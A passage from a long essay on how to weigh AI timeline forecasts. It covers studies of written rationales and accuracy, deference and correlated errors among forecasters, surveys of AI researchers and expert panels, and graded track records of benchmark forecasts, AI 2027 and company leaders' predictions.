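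Someone comparing two published AI timelines usually has only one piece of reasoning from each forecaster. If timelines behaved like tournament questions, choosing the better-written one would be little better than tossing a coin. A reader with ten or more rationales from each forecaster can learn considerably more.

### One person's better and worse forecasts

Most of these results compare different people. They show that a person who reasons well in writing tends to forecast better, but a reader may also want to know which of one person's forecasts to trust.

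Zong and colleagues tested whether the text of a forecast indicates its accuracy, using 16,044 notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted companies' earnings. They compared each analyst's errors with that analyst's own average, so a generally good analyst had no advantage. Their programs could distinguish the more accurate notes from the less accurate ones by text alone about 60 to 70% of the time, for companies and years not in the training data.

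On the forecasting website, people who expressed more uncertainty were more accurate, but in the analysts' notes, the accurate forecasts used less uncertain language. Both can be true if good forecasters hedge more than bad ones overall, but hedge least when they have good evidence. Sudden confidence about AGI is therefore more informative when it comes from a usually cautious forecaster than from someone who always sounds sure.

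The earnings study is weakened by the fact that some companies are harder to predict than others. An analyst may write hesitantly about a volatile company and also make a larger error, without having reasoned any worse. The 2026 results give a little more support for the idea that a person's forecasts are more accurate when their rationales are better. A rationale's own score predicted the accuracy of that forecast slightly better than the writer's average score did (0.16 against 0.11). But the link between quality and accuracy is clearer when comparing different people than when comparing one person's forecasts.

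### What reasons add to a track record

When a forecaster has a track record, past accuracy is a better guide than the quality of their written reasoning. Karvetski and colleagues studied 990 cases in which a forecaster took part in two consecutive seasons. Accuracy in the first season correlated at 0.70 with accuracy in the second, while the average rationale score correlated at 0.55 with second-season accuracy. In this comparison the researchers gave more credit to people who answered more questions, which probably raised both correlations because diligent people tend to stay diligent.

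The study compared past accuracy and rationale scores separately, so the value of using both depends on how much they overlap. Past accuracy alone accounts for 49% of the variation between forecasters (0.70 squared). Using both would account for 58% if the two had a correlation of 0.4, and 52% if it were 0.6. At about 0.8, the rationales would add nothing. A reader who already knows that someone has forecast well on many similar questions should therefore expect a modest gain from reading their reasons.

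Rationales are more useful when a forecaster's track record is short or missing. For single forecasts, the score of the accompanying rationale predicted accuracy slightly better than the forecaster's accuracy in the previous season did (0.16 against 0.13), though both were weak predictors.

Written reasons can also help in combining a crowd's forecasts. Kotamraju and Blanco (2021), in *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts*, trained a program to answer yes or no to Good Judgment Open questions on each day they were open. The program was right 78.8% of the time when given only people's probabilities and 80.8% when also given their justifications. In the last quarter of the time a question was open, a simple weighted vote did better than the program, presumably because the crowd had more evidence by then.

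Their most striking result was on the hardest quarter of questions, where simple voting was right on 29% of days and the full program on 64%. Voting was bound to do badly there because the researchers had picked out hard questions by how often it got them wrong. A version of the program that read the question but not the justifications reached 59%, so the justifications added about five or six percentage points.

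Karvetski and colleagues took the first 30 forecasts on each question and kept only the most promising. The result improved most clearly when they chose forecasters by past accuracy or average rationale score. Choosing individual forecasts by rationale quality helped little, because the median of a crowd already limits the influence of a few bad forecasts.

### Forecasters who give no reasons

Studies of rationales leave out people who don't write them, so they provide little direct evidence about thinly argued forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project data, people who wrote at least ten proper rationales in a season were, on average, 0.13 standard deviations more accurate than the average for everyone who answered the same questions. This advantage is small, and part of it may come from the effort that active participants put into everything.

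Kotamraju and Blanco also read 400 justifications themselves, all from days when their program had given the wrong answer. They found no logical argument in 62.5% of the justifications for wrong forecasts and in 47.5% of those for correct ones. One forecaster wrongly predicted that Google's AlphaGo would lose to the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, explaining, "Software isn't good enough yet".

Dividing 62.5 by 47.5 gives 1.3, so a missing argument raised the odds that a forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.3. A forecast that otherwise had a 50% chance of being wrong would have a 57% chance. The earlier example of the silent outsider assumed a stronger effect, with someone who lacked a careful analysis more than twice as likely to stay silent as someone who had one. However, people may skip an explanation on a website because they are in a hurry, and they have more reason to explain a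 public forecast of AGI.

### Questions that take decades

None of these studies tested anything like an AI timeline. Half of the Good Judgment Open questions were open for less than two months, and those in the 2019 tournament were open for 97 days on average. A reader can look up how often North Korea has launched missiles, but there are no past cases of AGI to count. Forecasters can compare it with the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons or ordinary software, and much of their disagreement is about which comparison to use. Because nobody knows which comparison class is right, using one is a weaker sign of a good forecast.

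The rationales in these studies were also much shorter than the reasoning behind many AI timelines. Half of those that GPT-4o graded had no more than 35 words. The studies mainly compare careless sentences with careful paragraphs, while a reader of AI timelines may have to choose between two models that each take many pages to explain. The scores distinguished poorly even among good short rationales, so they give little reason to think that the more impressive of two long models will be more accurate.

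A 2024 study by Tetlock and colleagues provides better evidence on long-range forecasts. It scored predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster for border changes as the predictions looked further ahead.

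The study suggests that expertise can remain useful over decades on some subjects. It also suggests a partial test for AI forecasters, who might first show that they can beat well-informed outsiders on questions about the next year or two. But nuclear arsenals and borders rarely change, so a forecaster can do well by predicting little change, while someone predicting AGI has to judge when a large change will come. And because the study compared specialists with generalists, it can't show whether experts with better written reasons were more accurate over such long periods.

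### Demanding reasons

*The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an April 2024 forum post, argues that readers can learn little from many forecasts on very important questions. One example is a Google DeepMind paper on dangerous AI capabilities, which included predictions from forecasters working with the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. The paper reported substantial disagreement among the forecasters and listed a few of the points in dispute, but gave no complete argument or model.

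The post acknowledges that the forecasters it discusses have excellent or nearly excellent records, so its complaint applies even when readers have good grounds to trust the numbers. A civil servant who knows only that someone's median forecast for AGI is 2040 can't tell how the date should change if governments restrict chip exports. If the forecaster explains that the median depends on computing power growing at its present rate, the civil servant can make at least a rough adjustment.

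A sceptic could reply that officials who ask for reasons may simply distrust the numbers, and that an explanation may only give them something else to distrust, especially if an AI wrote it. Bare numbers can also be useful, because two people can compare them to see quickly where they disagree, and therefore which reasons are worth discussing. A reader can learn something from a large change in a crowd's forecast over several years, even without accepting the crowd's current date.

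The tournament results support one of the sceptics' claims, that a long record of accurate forecasts is better evidence of skill than good writing. But nobody has such a record for AGI, and a record wouldn't show a reader what would change the forecast. It makes sense to ask for reasons mainly to learn from them, and to give forecasters only modest extra weight for supplying them.

Forecasters can also learn to write the kind of rationale that readers reward. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some participants to a course on probability. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 new forecasters who took it with 199 who had no training. The trained group wrote longer rationales and used more facts and statistical reasoning, but the two groups had almost the same average accuracy. Earlier analyses of the same tournament found that training improved accuracy somewhat, so the course may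 have had a benefit that didn't show up in this sample. Either way, a forecaster who learns to cite base rates and admit uncertainty may improve the rationale much more than the forecast.

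## Surveys of experts and of the people who defer to them

Many people take their AI timeline from a person they trust, or from a survey of people who work in the field, without comparing anyone's written reasons. Surveys can show where these timelines come from and how much thought went into them.

### Whom people defer to

In October 2022 the researcher Sam Clarke surveyed users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where AI timelines are a regular topic. The survey asked whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on timelines, and 91 people answered. Clarke's write-up, *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), reports that respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on timelines, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky came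 next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Counting first choices more heavily than third choices changed the order a little but not the overall pattern.

Clarke also grouped people whose views depend on similar assumptions. One group, centred on the funder Open Philanthropy, included Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano, so a respondent who named all three was relying on something closer to one source than to three.

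Anyone could take the survey, so the 91 respondents probably don't represent the forums' users, let alone people who make decisions based on AI timelines. The survey didn't ask how much weight respondents gave to each person. Respondents had to decide for themselves how much checking turns deference into an independent impression, and some may have overstated their independence because they liked the idea of having their own view. One commenter suggested that the results show whom people claim to defer to.

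Another commenter, who had taken the survey, couldn't remember whether they had named themselves but suspected that they had. Looking back, they thought the view they had called their own was mostly confusion, disagreement with other people's methods, and intuitions absorbed from the people around them. Dates from Cotra and Kokotajlo had influenced them more than they would have wanted, even though they would have given those forecasts less weight if they had come across them for the first time. If other respondents were in the same position, the survey undercounted deference.

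### Counting opinions that share a source

Clarke had raised this problem when advertising the survey in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*. Clarke suspected that everything people know about timelines comes from the same ten or so people, though the number was a guess. A community could then believe it had more or less worked out when AGI will arrive simply because its members kept hearing the same dates.

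A standard formula gives the size of the problem. Suppose that n forecasters are equally accurate on average, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Averaging their forecasts is then as good as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If each forecaster's error has variance σ², the average of n forecasts has an error variance of (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). The average of m independent forecasts has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula for the effective number.

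| Correlation between errors | 5 people | 20 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Twenty people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count for about 1.9 people with independent errors. If each of the twenty is typically wrong by ten years, their average will typically be wrong by about seven, compared with about two if their errors were independent. Adding more people of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 2.

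A forecaster from outside the group adds much more information than another member. If there were two camps of ten forecasters, with a correlation of 0.8 inside each camp and none between them, each camp would provide as much information as about 1.2 independent forecasters. An eleventh member would add less than 0.01 to that, while someone who belongs to neither camp would add a full 1, as long as the reader doesn't simply average all 21 answers. The student who has already heard several forecasters from Kokotajlo's circle would learn more from one economist than from another member of that circle. The same applies to economists who all reason from the slow spread of electricity, since they are likely to be wrong together.

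In the formula, r is the correlation between people's errors, which is different from how much they agree. Two meteorologists may both forecast rain because each has a good instrument. Anyone can calculate r for weather forecasts by comparing past forecasts with what happened. AGI forecasts have no outcomes to check yet, so a reader has to guess r from how people formed their views, which is a strong reason to ask them about it.

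### How a group can agree on the wrong answer

Agreement can also result from a series of sensible decisions. Suppose five people are asked in turn whether AGI will arrive before 2035. Each starts at even odds and has one private hint, such as a remark from a friend at an AI company, that has a two in three chance of being right. Each person hears the earlier answers, combines them with their own hint, and says only "early" or "late". Anyone left at even odds goes with their own hint.

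| Speaker | Private hint | Odds of early arrival, from earlier answers | Odds after adding the hint | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early | 1:1 | 2:1 | Early |
| 2 | Early | 2:1 | 4:1 | Early |
| 3 | Late | 4:1 | 2:1 | Early |
| 4 | Late | 4:1 | 2:1 | Early |
| 5 | Late | 4:1 | 2:1 | Early |

The third speaker's hint favours late arrival, but the two earlier answers outweigh it, so the third speaker says "early". The fourth speaker knows the third would have said "early" with either hint, so the third answer adds no information and the odds stay at 4:1 for early arrival. Everyone afterwards is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade. All five people say "early", although three of the five hints favour "late" and the hints together put the odds at 2:1 against early arrival.

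A long line of people who follow these rules will settle on the wrong answer 20% of the time. If 21 people voted according to their private hints without hearing each other, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time.

The cascade depends on people stating their conclusions without probabilities. If they gave probabilities, the second speaker would say 80% and the third 67%, and listeners could infer the third speaker's hint from the drop. The fourth would then say 50% and the fifth 33%, which is the probability the five hints support. People who discuss AI timelines often do give a median or a probability, so a complete cascade is unlikely. But many describe themselves only as having "short timelines" or "long timelines", and a listener seldom knows who heard whom first.

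It also helps to say whom you defer to, as Cotra has done. Some time after the survey, she wrote that she now deferred heavily on AI timelines to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and similar engineers at Redwood and METR. She thought they understood the important conceptual arguments as deeply as she did and had much more hands-on experience with the most capable AI systems, which she didn't use regularly in her own work.

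Cotra's and Greenblatt's forecasts are therefore not independent, and a forum user who still deferred to Cotra was indirectly deferring to those engineers. The AI Futures Project's November forecast also relied heavily on METR, so a mistake by METR could now move several well-known forecasts in the same direction. Because Cotra gave her reason, other people can judge it for themselves. Someone who thinks the main obstacles to AGI are chips, power and regulation may value hands-on experience with AI systems less than she does.

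### Thousands of quick answers

Surveys of AI researchers reach far beyond these forums. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) wrote in October 2023 to everyone they could contact who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong opinions about AI risk, and offered $50 for taking part. About 15%, or 2,778 people, replied.

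Only 7.6% of these researchers said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. The *FAQ* (2025) from AI Impacts, which runs the survey, says that answering all the questions takes about 15 minutes. For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities without explanation, so the survey contains a very large number of forecasts with little supporting argument.

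The survey randomly divided respondents into two groups to test whether wording mattered. One group of 1,714 gave dates for HLMI, which is defined by tasks. The other 774 gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included an instruction to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The two earlier surveys in the series had asked the same questions.

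| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do all tasks | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 forecasts oddly put machines that can do every task 69 years before machines that can do every job. According to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post by a former AI Impacts employee, Katja Grace had meant "task" broadly enough to include any occupation. Machines that can do every task could then do every job, so the date for tasks should be the same as the date for jobs or later.

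Nobody knows why the answers differ so much. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people answering the question about occupations may have allowed for a catastrophe. The former employee doubts that most respondents read the wording that closely. Some may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and guessed when employers would replace everyone. They would then be predicting that people keep their jobs for more than 50 years after machines can do the work better and for less money. Others may have thought of tasks as mental and of occupations as partly physical.

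The examples that respondents saw first may also have influenced their answers. Before giving a date for all occupations, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Many of those asked about all tasks had just considered items such as folding laundry, most of which researchers expected AI to manage within ten years. Someone who has just thought about surgeons will probably picture a harder problem than someone who has just thought about laundry. Similarly, the former employee's best guess is that people picture a "task" as something narrow.

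A smaller change in wording also moved the forecast date. Half the respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving, and the other half gave the probability that it would arrive by certain years. The 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second, although both were asked about the same distribution.

### What the researchers' answers are worth

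Someone who wanted a researchers' date for human-level AI could choose from several in the 2023 survey, ranging from 2040 to 2116. The two question formats give 2040 and 2057 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or 2047 combined. Respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human ability, and extrapolating that progress gives a median of 2042. Pooling the answers about tasks and occupations gives 2073, while the answers about occupations alone give 2116.

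People with a settled view of when AGI will arrive wouldn't change it by decades because a question was worded differently, so most of these respondents probably worked out an answer on the spot. The exact year is therefore weak evidence, whether a company cites 2047 to show that AGI is near or a sceptic cites 2116 to show it isn't.

The later dates also depend on the analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years answered for at most 50 years ahead, so any date after the 2070s relies on the shape of the curve. The fitted curves also assume that the milestone will eventually happen, but the former AI Impacts employee suggests reading 2116 as "maybe never".

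The number of respondents doesn't make the date more reliable either. A large sample gives a precise estimate of what researchers think on average, but they could all be wrong for the same reason. If the correlation between their errors were only 0.1, a survey of 1,714 people would be about as informative as a survey of ten people whose errors were independent. The shift between surveys suggests that researchers react to the same news. Their date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months that included the launch of ChatGPT.

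Even so, the civil servant can conclude that, under either wording, the field as a whole didn't treat arrival within about 15 years as negligible. Researchers gave a 10% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2027 and a 10% chance of them doing all occupations by 2037. Grace similarly argues in the FAQ that every policy on AI already depends on somebody's guess about the future, and that the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of one official. Grace still regards the stated guesses as rough estimates that should prompt more careful analysis.

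Forecasts based on explicit models don't clearly do better. Grace and colleagues compare several forecasts that Epoch AI reviewed in 2023. The models' medians ranged from 2052 to after 3000, while four forecasts based mainly on judgement fell between 2039 and 2060. Those four may not be independent, because two came from Cotra and Karnofsky, whom Clarke had put in the same group. The models disagree more, but a reader can find the assumptions that cause the disagreement.

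The 2023 figures are also getting old. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and described its results in October 2025 as "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review published in April, still took researchers' median date of 2047 from the 2023 survey. It also tied that date to a much weaker milestone than the one in the survey, describing HLMI as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person.

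### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel avoids some of these problems by surveying the same people every month. They include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Participants also explain their answers, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations from the early rounds. Readers therefore get a summary of the arguments for fast and slow progress, although the median forecast doesn't follow from any one of them.

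The Forecasting Research Institute ran the round in which experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, and superforecasters 2047, from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It also asked about METR's time-horizon test, which measures the length of the software tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, in hours of expert human work. Another question used the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("century"), agriculture at 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans at 10.

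| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| AI's impact by 2040, asked in summer 2025 (mean level) | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| AI's impact by 2040, asked in spring 2026 (mean level) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

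The institute reported a change since 2025 only for the impact question, so the panel doesn't show whether experts had changed their dates for AGI. Superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by about twice as much as experts did, which halved the gap between the two groups. Both groups may have reacted to the same new AI systems, or some superforecasters may have read the experts' published forecasts and moved towards them. Their closer agreement would give a reader much extra confidence only in the first case.

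Many individual forecasts changed more than the averages did. Between the two rounds, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered it by more than that, while the average expert's forecast shifted by 0.2. Many of the larger changes cancelled out. Even people who forecast AI every month can have fairly unsettled views about 2040.

Murphy and colleagues found that roughly half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A reader who adopted one randomly chosen expert's distribution would therefore leave out about half the variance. Including the disagreement makes the spread about 1.4 times as wide, which supports Ord's case for broad timelines.

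The AGI question asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, so an expert who thinks colleagues will be slow to admit it should give a later date than their own estimate for AGI. Answers to questions of this form are easy to misreport. The institute presented a 2025 result as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, then reworded it after outside criticism. Experts had predicted what share of the panel would say that such progress had happened, and their average answer was 23%.

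The panel's shorter-range forecasts soon began to look too low. When the spring round opened, the best AI system could complete 1.5-hour tasks with an 80% success rate, and the median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of December. On May 8, three days before the round closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That increase was more than four fifths of the growth the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

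## Track records of AI forecasts and forecasters

The expert panel's forecast for software tasks began to look too low within weeks. Other groups have also underestimated AI progress since 2021, and enough of their short-range predictions have now resolved to compare forecasters' accuracy.

### Benchmark forecasts since 2021

From 2021 to 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of how AI systems would score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, including a set of competition math problems called MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the actual MATH score was so high that their forecasts had given it very little probability. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were the best calibrated. Machine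 learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

A larger comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity up to 2100 and answered many shorter-range questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI achieved. The last column is the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

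| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Even the experts gave the Olympiad result less than one chance in ten, but they did better than the superforecasters on all four questions. The four results aren't independent, because the same improvement in language models underlies all of them. If they amount to a single result, a reader who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should now favour the experts by only about 3 to 1. If they were independent, the reader would multiply the four ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' and favour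 the experts by about 65 to 1.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated climate technology. For example, the median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters' low AI forecasts therefore didn't come from a general doubt about new technology.

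Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Anyone who predicts that AI progress will soon depart from its trend, in either direction, is attempting something that most of these forecasters did badly.

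### Four months of argument

The tournament also tested whether each side could persuade the other. Participants explained their forecasts, discussed them for months and could earn money for persuading others. At the end, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups' forecasts differed most, in percentage points, on AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side materially changed the other's views.

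People may look for evidence that confirms their opinion when they don't expect an outcome to embarrass them soon. Participants who worried most about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Some participants blamed the format. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one recalled that feedback often took more than a week, and by then they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another had never changed their mind through a comment thread and had wanted to set up calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The result is therefore weak evidence that either side's arguments were bad, but it suggests that an outsider shouldn't expect specialists to settle their disagreement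 just by exchanging written reasons.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people to forecast the coming year, and Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 participants. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, compared with a median of 2047 in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Three quarters gave such AI more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

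The survey covered five benchmarks related to AI research. On RE-Bench, which consists of open-ended machine learning problems, a score of 0 matches the starting code's performance and a score of 1 matches the level set by human experts.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
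| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. This is a good result for a year in which AI scores more than doubled on Cybench and nearly tripled on OSWorld.

The same people did worse on questions about AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. One reason was that the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure gives only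 $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

Three more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, although three questions are too few to show much.

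Only a few dozen respondents gave reasons. Epoch AI found 33 rationales for the revenue forecasts, of which 22 were too vague to show whether the writer had understood the question. Some said they were extending a trend but didn't specify which one. On RE-Bench, people with low forecasts tended to give no real argument, and one called theirs "a naive guess". A few of the highest forecasts were above the maximum possible score.

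Better-argued forecasts weren't always more accurate. People who expected a very high score on SWE-Bench Verified pointed out that companies competed on it, that the newest models suited its tasks, and that scores on other benchmarks had risen quickly once they passed the middle of the range. Epoch AI's analyst thought these arguments were broadly right and was puzzled that the score had stopped near 81%. An outsider who followed the best-argued forecasts on this benchmark would have overestimated the score.

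Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than the others did, but were about as accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. However, nine tenths of respondents expected it by 2040, so the comparison includes very few people with timelines as long as the expert panel's 2050.

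### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest has another survey for 2026. Many other forecasts for this year have already proved wrong. In October, the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts by several groups, including his own, with 18 months of results. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts underestimated it less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

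| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
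| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's and still much too low. He blames two mistakes. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly return to its old rate. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when on a trend of steady doubling it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts have been more accurate since.

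The largest failure was on the mathematics question. Todd himself gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be much smaller than he expected. Benson-Tilsen made a similar argument for such a gap in his debate with Demski.

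These results favour people who expected fast progress, but they all come from one short period. In a year when progress happens to be fast, the most optimistic forecasters will look skilful whether or not they had good reasons. The superforecasters' record is more informative, because they underestimated progress in Steinhardt's experiment, in the 2022 tournament and again this year.

### AI 2027 and Situational Awareness

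AI 2027 included many numbers in its story so that it could be checked later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), by the same writers, calculates how fast the world was moving compared with the story for each quantity, where 1 means equally fast and 0.5 means half as fast.

The group's overall figure was about 0.65. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but seven of them were about computing power, so the group preferred to average by category. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified had reached 74.5% by the summer of 2025, short of the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the story.

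Two grades depended on what the group compared progress against. The length of software tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error. The estimated boost that AI gives to AI research was far behind the prediction. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Growth since then had been closer to the prediction.

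A pace of 0.65 can be turned into dates. The story was published in April 2025, and its main events fill 2027, which began 21 months later. At 0.65 of the speed, those 21 months become 32, so the events would begin at the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. Todd reported in October 2026 that the pace had been between 0.7 and 0.9. The same arithmetic then has them beginning between March and October 2027. (In February the group expected a later start than this method gives, because it thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.)

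The story underestimated AI revenue this year. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It may turn out to have greatly overestimated progress in software. In a central run of the original model, AI could complete tasks of about three working weeks, 80% of the time, by the end of 2026. In October, Todd thought that AI was on track for tasks of about six hours, a twentieth as long.

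AI 2027 described the path its writers thought most likely, but their median forecasts were later, so they thought the world would probably fall behind the story. Progress at 0.65 or 0.8 times the story's pace is therefore compatible with well-calibrated forecasts. It is also evidence against critics who called the story a fantasy, at least for its first 18 months. The boldest predictions are for 2027 and can't be checked yet.

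Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, has a similar record. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted enormous spending on AI, and companies have spent even more than he expected. He also expected openly released models to fall behind as American companies kept their methods secret, but by mid-2026 the best open models were only about three to six months behind. That error matters more for his policy advice than for his timeline, since he wanted governments to treat the companies' methods as state secrets. His two most important predictions, AGI by 2027 and a US government project to build it, have not been settled.

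### Company leaders' deadlines

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent public predictions. By August it had settled five, and only one had come true, that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. The other four were wrong. Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code.

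This looks much worse than Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. One reason is that the website picks the loudest predictions, which are likely to be among the least careful. Another is that it grades each prediction as a hit or a miss, so an event that arrives two months late counts the same as one that never happens. Todd instead looks at how late the event was. By his rule of thumb, whatever a leader expected in six months took six to 18 months.

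Graders also have to interpret vague claims. The website marks Altman's prediction about agents as a miss, but the AI Futures Project judged its own statement that AIs would "function more like employees" in 2025 to be fairly accurate. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He was wrong if he meant all the code in the world, but if he meant code at the leading AI companies, a grader would need figures from inside those companies. His prediction would have been much easier to check if he had named the company and the measure.

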